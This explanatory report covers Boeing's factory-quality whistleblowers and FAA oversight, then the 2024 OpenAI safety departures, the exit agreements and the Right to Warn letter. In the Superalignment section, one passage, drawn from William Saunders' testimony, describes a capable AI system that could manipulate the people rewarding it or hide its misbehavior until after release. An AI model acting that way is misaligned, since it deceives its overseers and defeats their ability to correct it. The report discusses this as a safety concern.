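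A year later, The Seattle Times reported that Boeing planned to cut about 900 inspectors in Washington state over two years, nearly a third of the total. Its head of quality wanted inspectors to check some work once in every 100 or 1,000 parts instead of on every aircraft. Boeing said it would remove inspections only where defects were rare. The machinists' union replied that defects looked rare because managers pressed inspectors to have mechanics fix them informally, "essentially masking defects". The union had jobs to protect, but by 2019 the FAA had substantiated several cases of Boeing failing to document defects. Boeing said those cases were isolated.

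In May 2021 the FAA objected again to the program, which Boeing was by then calling Verification Optimization. The FAA said that Boeing had assigned inspections to mechanics who lacked the proper training, and that it could find no process explaining how the company justified removing mandatory inspections. It also said that inspectors could not approve a functional test, which checks that a system works, just by reading the paperwork. An anonymous whistleblower told the subcommittee that Boeing had repackaged ideas the FAA had already rejected.

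The FAA later said that Boeing had corrected these problems, but it took no action on aircraft already in service that had missed the inspections. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president of quality, told the NTSB that "we are undoing much of what was done there" and that she did not think the company had properly considered all the risks. Her statement is stronger evidence against the program than any of the whistleblowers' allegations, because she had reason to defend it.

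The dispute was not fully settled. In its 2024 audit, the FAA found a quality record with spaces only for mechanics' stamps, and the manager of the shop said the shop had no quality inspector. The agency told the subcommittee that mechanics could inspect their own work successfully if Boeing trained and monitored them properly.

Boeing still had the inspection that would have caught the missing door plug bolts, though it never took place because nobody created the removal record. But an inspector approved the related work from paperwork alone, a method the FAA had rejected for functional tests two years earlier.

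### David Calhoun's testimony

On June 18, 2024, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, appeared before the subcommittee. Relatives of people killed in Boeing crashes were in the room. Calhoun had been on the board in 2019 when Ed Pierson wrote to it about conditions at Renton. The subcommittee had released more than 200 pages of documents the night before, including Mohawk's complaint and Barnett's testimony, so Calhoun had little time to prepare answers to the new claims.

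Senator Josh Hawley told him that whistleblowers had accused Boeing of "cutting every possible corner on quality and safety", according to SupplyChainBrain. Hawley added that employees who raised concerns said they had faced reassignment, retaliation and physical threats.

*Boeing bosses accused of ‘strip mining’ company for profit in Senate hearing* (ktemoc, 2024) is a blog repost of The Guardian's report of the hearing. Calhoun acknowledged that "something went wrong" at Boeing and that some employees had suffered retaliation for raising concerns about safety and quality. He could not say how many managers Boeing had fired for retaliating. The number was not "on the tip of my tongue", he said, "but I know it happens". "It" may refer to the firings or the retaliation.

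Calhoun's admission was a general one, so it does not settle whether Boeing retaliated against Mohawk or anyone else in particular.

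## What the FAA, the Justice Department and Boeing did

By the time David Calhoun testified in June 2024, the FAA had barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production, audited its factory and made it write a plan to fix its quality problems. Over the next two years the agency fined Boeing, then lifted most of its restrictions on the company. The whistleblowers' influence on these decisions is hard to measure. The FAA acted mainly because of the door plug accident, and most safety complaints it receives from aviation workers end without a finding that anyone broke a rule.

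### The factory audit and the 90-day plan

For six weeks after the accident, FAA inspectors checked how Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems were building the 737 MAX. Each product audit covered one aspect of production. Boeing failed 33 of 89 audits and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to New York Times figures in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). FAA Administrator Michael Whitaker said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" and included how workers managed tools and the order in which they did jobs. Ed Pierson had complained in 2018 that workers at the same factory were doing jobs out of order.

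A failed audit could mean a missing stamp or a missing bolt, so these failure rates don't show how serious the problems were. The FAA withheld the details because its investigation was continuing. Its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) named only the general areas at fault: manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control.

Boeing presented its plan on May 30. The FAA (2024) had required the plan to cover simpler work instructions, closer supervision of suppliers, better training, more internal audits and a stronger system for employees to report safety concerns. Senior FAA officials began meeting with Boeing weekly to review its performance figures.

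Whitaker told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2024 that the FAA had been too hands-off before the accident, focusing too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspections. In September he was the only witness at a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing titled *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture*.

Boeing's chief financial officer acknowledged that for years the company had prioritized "the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right", according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Pierson, Santiago Paredes and Merle Meyers had all said much the same.

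### From 38 aircraft a month toward 47

In January 2024 the FAA (2024) said it would not let Boeing raise 737 MAX production or add another 737 MAX production line until Boeing had resolved its quality problems. This capped production at 38 aircraft a month. It was probably the FAA's strongest measure, because Boeing earns its money by delivering aircraft. However, when the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing's output had been well below the previous limit.

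Before the next increase, Boeing tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month, according to AviationPros. It then passed a final FAA review in May 2026. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg predicted that the company would reach that rate within a couple of months, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

Bryan Bedford, who by then led the FAA, said the agency was "absolutely comfortable" with the increase. He added that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful", according to the Miami Herald (2026). Most Americans would probably agree, but this is the same economic pressure Senator Ron Johnson described in 2024.

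Boeing did not reach 47 as quickly as Ortberg had predicted. Wing production lagged, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In late November 2026 the company was still trying to move up from 42 and said it would not rush, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). That approach is better than in 2018, when managers kept the Renton line moving with tens of thousands of jobs behind schedule, although the wing shortage leaves Boeing little choice but to go slowly.

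Boeing is also starting up another 737 assembly line, the North Line in Everett. Boeing can't deliver aircraft from the line until it completes an FAA audit, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

The FAA seems to have been more demanding about design as well. In August 2026 it certified the 737 MAX 7 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and the alerts pilots receive. In the original MAX program, the agency did not learn of Boeing's more powerful version of MCAS until after the first crash.

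### A $3.1 million penalty

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Ryan (2026) writes in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but that the payment did not become public until Reuters reported it in September 2026.

The FAA cited hundreds of quality-system violations at Renton and at Spirit's Wichita factory, along with violations related to the door plug. It also said a Boeing employee had pressured an authorized representative to approve an aircraft that did not meet the applicable standards. Earlier surveys had recorded only perceptions of pressure among Boeing's delegated staff, but this time the FAA cited a specific incident, and Boeing paid the penalty.

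The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority. Even so, the fine was about one two-thousandth of the $6.3 billion that Boeing expected its 787 production problems to cost. A fine this small is unlikely to change how a company as large as Boeing weighs a late delivery against a proper inspection. The fine's main value may be as an official record of the violations.

### Can Boeing approve its own aircraft again?

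In August 2023, five months before the door plug accident, FAA managers began trying to give Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787. The official who drafted the request said Boeing's quality had improved steadily. But the DOT Office of Inspector General checked the FAA's 737 inspection records and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had risen by about 0.09 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, a total increase of nearly three. More thorough inspections might explain some of the increase.

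The FAA also told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the power but could not produce them. It agreed to write some and accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations.

The FAA had better evidence in July 2026, when it returned the power in full after alternating with Boeing for eight months. Alternating is a sensible way to test whether Boeing's representatives are more lenient than the FAA's inspectors at the end of production. But it can't reveal defects that both groups overlook, such as the missing door plug bolts.

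In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because Boeing lacked records of some production checks, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). John Barnett had argued with managers for years about records in the same program, though not about these checks.

That month the inspector general announced a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, citing the door plug accident among its reasons. According to Focal News, the office had not audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers since 2008. The German trade site airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* that the audit will also examine the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk. In 2024 the inspector general had criticized the old method because inspectors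 did not use Boeing's data to decide which parts of a factory to check. The FAA said it would cooperate fully.

### The rise in tips after the accident

The FAA received 126 whistleblower tips about Boeing from January 5 through May 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). The monthly rate rose roughly 28-fold, from fewer than one to about 26.

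Most of the increase probably came from people who became more willing to report problems, or who learned how to, since Boeing's factories can't have become 28 times worse in a few weeks. Whitaker encouraged whistleblowers to come forward, and Boeing asked employees to report concerns to the FAA or through Speak Up. Some people may also have reported things they had seen on the news, or problems that other workers had already reported.

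The low figure for 2023 is therefore more worrying than the high one for 2024. A regulator that hears from only 11 people in a year at a company with many thousands of factory workers could easily conclude that little is wrong. But the count doesn't show how many of the 126 tips were accurate.

### Why most complaints end without a violation

From 2020 through 2023 the FAA received 728 complaints about aircraft safety, according to a Seattle Times analysis of the agency's reports to Congress, which Malone describes in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*. The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before trying to establish the facts, and found violations in only 8.5 percent of the total.

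These complaints came from people across aviation, including airline workers and the FAA's own employees. Walsh mistakenly describes them as complaints against Boeing in *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. We can't tell from the analysis whether complaints about Boeing fared better or worse than the rest.

The 8.5 percent, or about 62 complaints, is a share of all complaints, including those the FAA dismissed at the start. If it dismissed around 290, it investigated about 440 and found a violation in roughly one in seven of those, which is still a low rate.

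The FAA disputed parts of the analysis. It said it investigated more complaints than the newspaper had claimed, and that its Office of Audit and Evaluation, which handles them, was more independent than the article implied. An FAA spokesman noted that the law forbids the agency's administrator from blocking an investigation. Critics replied that the administrator still has the final say on the results. In May 2024 the FAA had said that it investigates "every single one" of the whistleblower complaints it receives. That is hard to reconcile with the early dismissals, unless the agency counts a preliminary review as an investigation or meant only the new complaints about Boeing.

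One explanation for the low rate is that most complaints are weak. A mechanic may see a real problem without knowing that an engineer has already approved it, or may not give investigators enough detail to find the aircraft. Tom Devine, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for nearly half a century, strongly criticizes the FAA's system but told Malone that other agencies also dismiss a large share of their complaints before a full review.

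Some complaints may also be correct without counting as successes. The FAA dismisses a complaint that repeats one it is already investigating, so if ten workers report the same missing part, nine may appear in the figures as failures. It can also reject a complaint because it sees no threat to the whistleblower's job, whether or not the aircraft is safe. Someone like Sam Salehpour, who disagrees with Boeing about how dangerous a gap is, may be describing a real hazard that breaks no rule.

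The other explanation is that the FAA investigates poorly. Malone reports that the agency closed investigations into problems like those behind the door plug accident, such as missing documents and unqualified people doing safety-critical work. Closing them looks bad in hindsight, but a regulator with hundreds of closed cases will usually have some that resemble the latest accident.

The inspector general's 2024 audit is stronger evidence. By then, the FAA had closed only 14 of 34 allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, and those took 335 days on average. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing contributed to the delay by leaving out details that the FAA needed. These cases are separate from the 728 complaints, but they show that the FAA struggled to resolve allegations even when Boeing had passed them on.

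An outside investigator could test the two explanations by reopening a random sample of closed complaints, including those the FAA dismissed at the start, with full access to the factories and records. The share confirmed would show whether the complaints were mostly weak or the FAA was missing real problems. The agency could also help by publishing its reason for closing each complaint and separating the figures by company. Until then, the 8.5 percent figure is poor evidence about whether whistleblowers are usually right.

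### The criminal fraud case

The Justice Department's case against Boeing concerned what the company had told the FAA about MCAS, not the factory problems that most of the whistleblowers described in 2024. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and improved its controls against fraud. In March 2022 a jury acquitted former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, the only Boeing employee to stand trial.

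The door plug blew out two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance program. Boeing disputed this. In July it agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, pay another $243.6 million fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. Many relatives of the crash victims opposed the deal as far too lenient.

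Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the plea agreement in December 2024. He objected that it required the government to consider diversity when choosing the monitor and gave the court too small a role.

In May 2025 the Justice Department, now under the Trump administration, offered Boeing better terms. Boeing would not have to plead guilty and would hire a compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor. In return, the company would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case at the government's request on November 6, 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but that he lacked the authority to refuse the request simply because he disagreed with it.

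The dismissal ended the prosecution without a trial or conviction, and some of the families asked a federal appeals court to overturn it. Boeing had admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS. But no jury examined how far responsibility extended beyond those pilots, and the case did not test any of the factory whistleblowers' claims.

### Boeing's investigations of its own whistleblowers

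Boeing employees also filed more Speak Up reports after the accident. The number rose by more than 500 percent in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same period in 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024), although Boeing did not publish the actual numbers. Boeing called the increase a sign of progress toward a strong reporting culture. That may be true, but an increase right after an accident is weak evidence of lasting trust, and the number of reports doesn't show what managers did with them.

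Boeing set up a committee with the machinists' union and the FAA to review certain safety reports from union members, so that Boeing's managers would no longer be the only people judging them. It also moved the internal auditors who check the quality of its commercial aircraft into the safety chief's office to make them more independent.

In a survey of employees who act for the FAA, 12.1 percent reported interference with their work within the past year, down from 13.9 percent in 2022. About 600 people responded, so roughly 70 reported interference. If a similar number responded in 2022, the decrease was only about ten people.

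Boeing takes a much less generous view of its public critics. It investigated Sam Mohawk's claims twice and said it found no evidence that anyone had installed defective parts on aircraft. A spokeswoman told Malone that Boeing had investigated the public whistleblowers' claims about aircraft safety over several years and that "none" of them "were found to be valid". But she said that some of their claims had led to factory improvements, and that Mohawk's had been useful.

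These statements are compatible if Boeing means that workers broke rules but never made an aircraft unsafe, which is a narrow defense. The FAA had confirmed in 2017 that Barnett's factory was losing defective parts, and Boeing can't easily rule out that parts it lost ended up on aircraft. Boeing also reached these conclusions through its own investigations, so outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

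Mohawk did not get to discuss his concerns with Calhoun either. His lawyer said Calhoun had promised to meet him in the summer of 2024, but Calhoun stepped down first. Boeing confirmed this was why they did not meet.

### The engineers' union complaint

On April 18, 2024, the day after Salehpour testified, the union representing Boeing's engineers accused the company of retaliating against two of them in 2022. Both acted for the FAA under delegated certification. They argued with their supervisors about Boeing's practices for six months, and the company eventually re-evaluated the disputed engineering work. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *After shrugging off a $355 million first-quarter loss* that, according to the union, both then received "identical" negative performance evaluations, which Boeing uses to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs.

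Boeing said its investigators had reviewed documents, interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. The union's director, Ray Goforth, asked why the company would not give the union its report to the FAA, which he said the law required.

The re-evaluation suggests that the engineers had raised a legitimate concern, but doesn't show why their supervisors marked them down. The identical wording in their evaluations is suspicious if they did different work, but less so if one manager wrote both about the same dispute. Boeing's report might help to explain the low marks. Since May 2024 the FAA has been able to fine companies that retaliate against safety whistleblowers, as Schweller notes in *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* (2025).

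### Andrew Hopkins on changing Boeing's structure

In early 2025 Ortberg set out to change Boeing's culture, and a working group wrote five new values: safety and quality, people focus, trust, ownership and innovation. "Changing our culture starts with each of us," Ortberg told employees. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote a book about the 737 MAX, thinks this is the wrong way to change a culture.

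Hopkins (2025), in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, argues that a company can rarely change what adults value by telling them to value something else. But it can change what they do by changing who reports to whom, what managers measure and what the company rewards. A company that wants better quality should hire enough quality staff and have them answer to a senior quality executive instead of a local manager whose aircraft are behind schedule. Hopkins expects attitudes to change as a result. He also thinks the chief executive has to lead the change, so it can't start with "each of us".

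Hopkins bases much of this on research into organizations that run dangerous technologies with unusually few serious accidents. They tend to respond strongly to weak signs of trouble, which requires people to report those signs. He proposes a reporting system for Boeing that would work like this:

1. An employee with any concern writes it down, without having to decide whether it is serious enough to report.
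2. The report goes automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety office whose head answers to the chief executive.
3. The supervisor must reply with a plan for dealing with the concern, and the other recipients see the reply.
4. The safety office assesses the risk and checks that managers are dealing with the most serious problems.
5. Every three months, a panel at each site picks the most useful report, and its author receives $1,000 or more.

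Hopkins's system would address several of the complaints about Speak Up. A supervisor would still see a report like Mohawk's, but so would people with authority, who could notice if the supervisor buried it.

However, the system would expose employees to supervisors they may fear, so it depends on Boeing's ability to prevent retaliation. To address this, Hopkins would guarantee that the company will not punish anyone who makes a report or is named in one. This might make people more willing to admit mistakes, but taken literally it would also protect a manager who ordered someone to delete records. Boeing's existing approach, known as "just culture", excuses honest mistakes but not negligence or malice, and seems better suited to such cases.

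Hopkins argues persuasively that a list of values would not have helped Mohawk or Barnett, who already cared about quality but lacked the power to make their managers act. But he proposes a design without testing it at Boeing, and he slightly overstates the contrast with the company, since the new review committee and the auditors' move are also structural changes.

Boeing's current safety chief, Don Ruhmann, appears to share some of Hopkins's concerns. According to the airliners.de article *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*, he told a safety conference in November 2026 that managers who relied only on dashboards and reports risked losing touch as production rose, because difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor. He said employees would keep passing it on only if they felt heard, respected and, above all, protected.

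## The OpenAI departures and the Right to Warn letter of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and anyone who refused stood to lose equity that could be worth millions of dollars. The public found out because one researcher refused to sign. That same spring, both leaders of OpenAI's main team for long-term safety research left.

### The Superalignment team

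OpenAI wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control even more capable systems. AI companies train current models partly by having people reward behavior that looks right. William Saunders, who worked on the team, explained in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate those people, or hide its misbehavior until after its release.

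OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the work. In November 2023 Sutskever, who also sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other directors to fire chief executive Sam Altman. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had opposed him left the board. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that he stayed on the payroll but never went back to work.

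### Four resignations

Saunders resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI. He later told the Senate he had "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who specialized in forecasting, left in April. He had joined in 2022 hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but wrote that it "never made this pivot". He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to put safety first, and that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

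Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, the day after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. He gave no safety reason and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that one of his memos listed Altman's consistent patterns of behavior, beginning with "Lying". But the memo doesn't explain why he left six months after the fight over the board, so it's a mistake to count him among the people who resigned in protest over safety.

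Leike at first posted only "I resigned." On May 17, he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024). He later joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

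OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to concentrate more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about future ones.

OpenAI also said its safety researchers would do better inside the wider research division than apart from it. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. A separate team can easily end up with no influence on products, but it has a leader whose job is to fight for its resources. Kahn's sources said only Sutskever had enough standing in the company to secure them.

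More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August estimate that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described those who had left as "individually giving up" and did not claim to know all their reasons. Many prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought that AGI was decades away and that people like Kokotajlo exaggerated its dangers. If they were right, the departures might only show that a group with unusual beliefs no longer fit in at an increasingly commercial company.

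### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another Superalignment researcher, in April 2024. Most of what is public about the dismissal, including the reasons OpenAI gave him, comes from Aschenbrenner. The blogger thezvi sets out Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to stop spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

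The main reason OpenAI gave for firing him was a leak. Six months earlier he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. It also said he had not been forthcoming during its investigation and had discussed AI policy with outsiders in a way it disliked.

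He says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning for all this if he had not written the security memo. If that is true, the company punished him for taking a security problem to the directors who were supposed to oversee it. However, he may also have broken a real rule about sharing documents. Outsiders can't judge how serious the leak was without seeing the document.

Aschenbrenner was about to receive equity worth close to a million dollars. He says OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit agreement, and he refused.

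### How the exit agreement worked

Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. Employees earn it in stages, and once part of it has vested, they normally regard that part as theirs, like salary already paid.

Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for Vox, that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign, according to a passage from Vox's follow-up story that the blogger Hasnain quotes.

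OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the equity provision dated from 2019. The arrangement probably lasted so long because everyone who signed had also promised to keep it secret.

Kokotajlo didn't sign. On May 11 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. He said he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

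### OpenAI's retreat

Piper's article appeared on May 17, the day Leike explained his resignation. OpenAI told her it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. People close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and "did not know this was happening and i should have".

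Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers containing the equity terms, according to Business Insider, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman's signature doesn't prove he knew about the terms, since a chief executive may sign long legal documents without reading every clause. But Kwon admitted that his team had noticed the problem about a month before, so OpenAI knew about it before the press did and had not yet told its former employees.

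Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who was working for Anthropic by April 2025, went further. In a court declaration that month, he accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless it was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but AIWI counted only five who had publicly said that OpenAI released them. Most of the others may have had no reason to announce it.

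Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024, an Anthropic cofounder said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them in existing agreements.

That month OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects people who report securities violations. They said OpenAI's agreements had illegally required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI told senators on July 31 that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. The SEC has not publicly announced any action.

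The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements has the strongest support of any made about the company in 2024, because Vox published the documents and OpenAI changed them within a week.

### The letter of June 4

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021, then helped organize an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to share it. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the group.

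The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
2. They would create an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
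4. They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter, seven of them by name. Five of the seven had worked at OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The six anonymous signatories included four current OpenAI employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

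A person could sign without having seen anything dangerous. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and because he didn't want the letter to single out OpenAI.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported some protection for whistleblowers but thought this one would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, which he called "obviously crazy". He said that lab leaders had long tolerated employees talking openly about AI risk, trusting them not to share confidential information, and that the letter might destroy that trust.

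Achiam exaggerated somewhat. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate internal process if one existed. But the letter didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. In practice the employee would often decide, and one who was confident but wrong could release something dangerous.

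OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had set up that spring. Google declined to comment.

### The missing details

The journalist Casey Newton, who was sympathetic to the group, complained on the day the letter came out that it contained few details. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint to The New York Times, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton also thought such letters included surprisingly little about what safe development would look like.

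The signatories answered in the letter itself that their confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This is a reasonable defense for not giving more evidence. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat over criticism, but the duty to keep its secrets remained, and the most useful details would often have been secret. However, no agreement stopped the signatories from describing in general terms how a careful company would test a model or decide when to release it.

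More details came out over the following months, and some of them can be checked.

### Microsoft's test in India

Kokotajlo's complaint turned out to be right. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved the model. Microsoft admitted this after first denying it, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024). Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later told the Senate that the model had reached tens of thousands of users.

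Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, also testified about the episode in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that the company needed reliable habits before its technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's own AI company. She is a fairly credible witness because she admitted things that helped each side.

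Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a separate incident in a video deposition for the same case. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board, according to AI Directory. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the jurors believed Murati.

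### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, three people told The Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the framework's tests to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

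A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests had taken place in a single week. He called the schedule "squeezed" but said the week was long enough to complete them. The team had spent several weeks on practice runs and had human evaluators ready in different cities. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

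Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The team member said of the process, "Let's not do it again." The party is weak evidence of recklessness, since even the worried employees expected the model to pass. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favor, because it gave the company a way to keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But a rushed team may miss a warning sign, and then nobody would know to use the fallback.

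Competition may help explain the hurry. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage the model.

### The missing computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power also has good support. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Five of them said the shortage worsened after the board tried to remove Altman. One disagreed, saying the team had been short from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

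The promise was vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 5 percent a year for four years or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Spread evenly, it would have come to about 4 percent in the ten months before OpenAI dissolved the team. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. If those percentages refer to the same total, OpenAI was well behind an even schedule, though it could have planned to catch up later.

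We don't know how much this slowed the research. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Security gaps

Saunders told the Senate that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A thief who copied a model could run it without any of OpenAI's safeguards.

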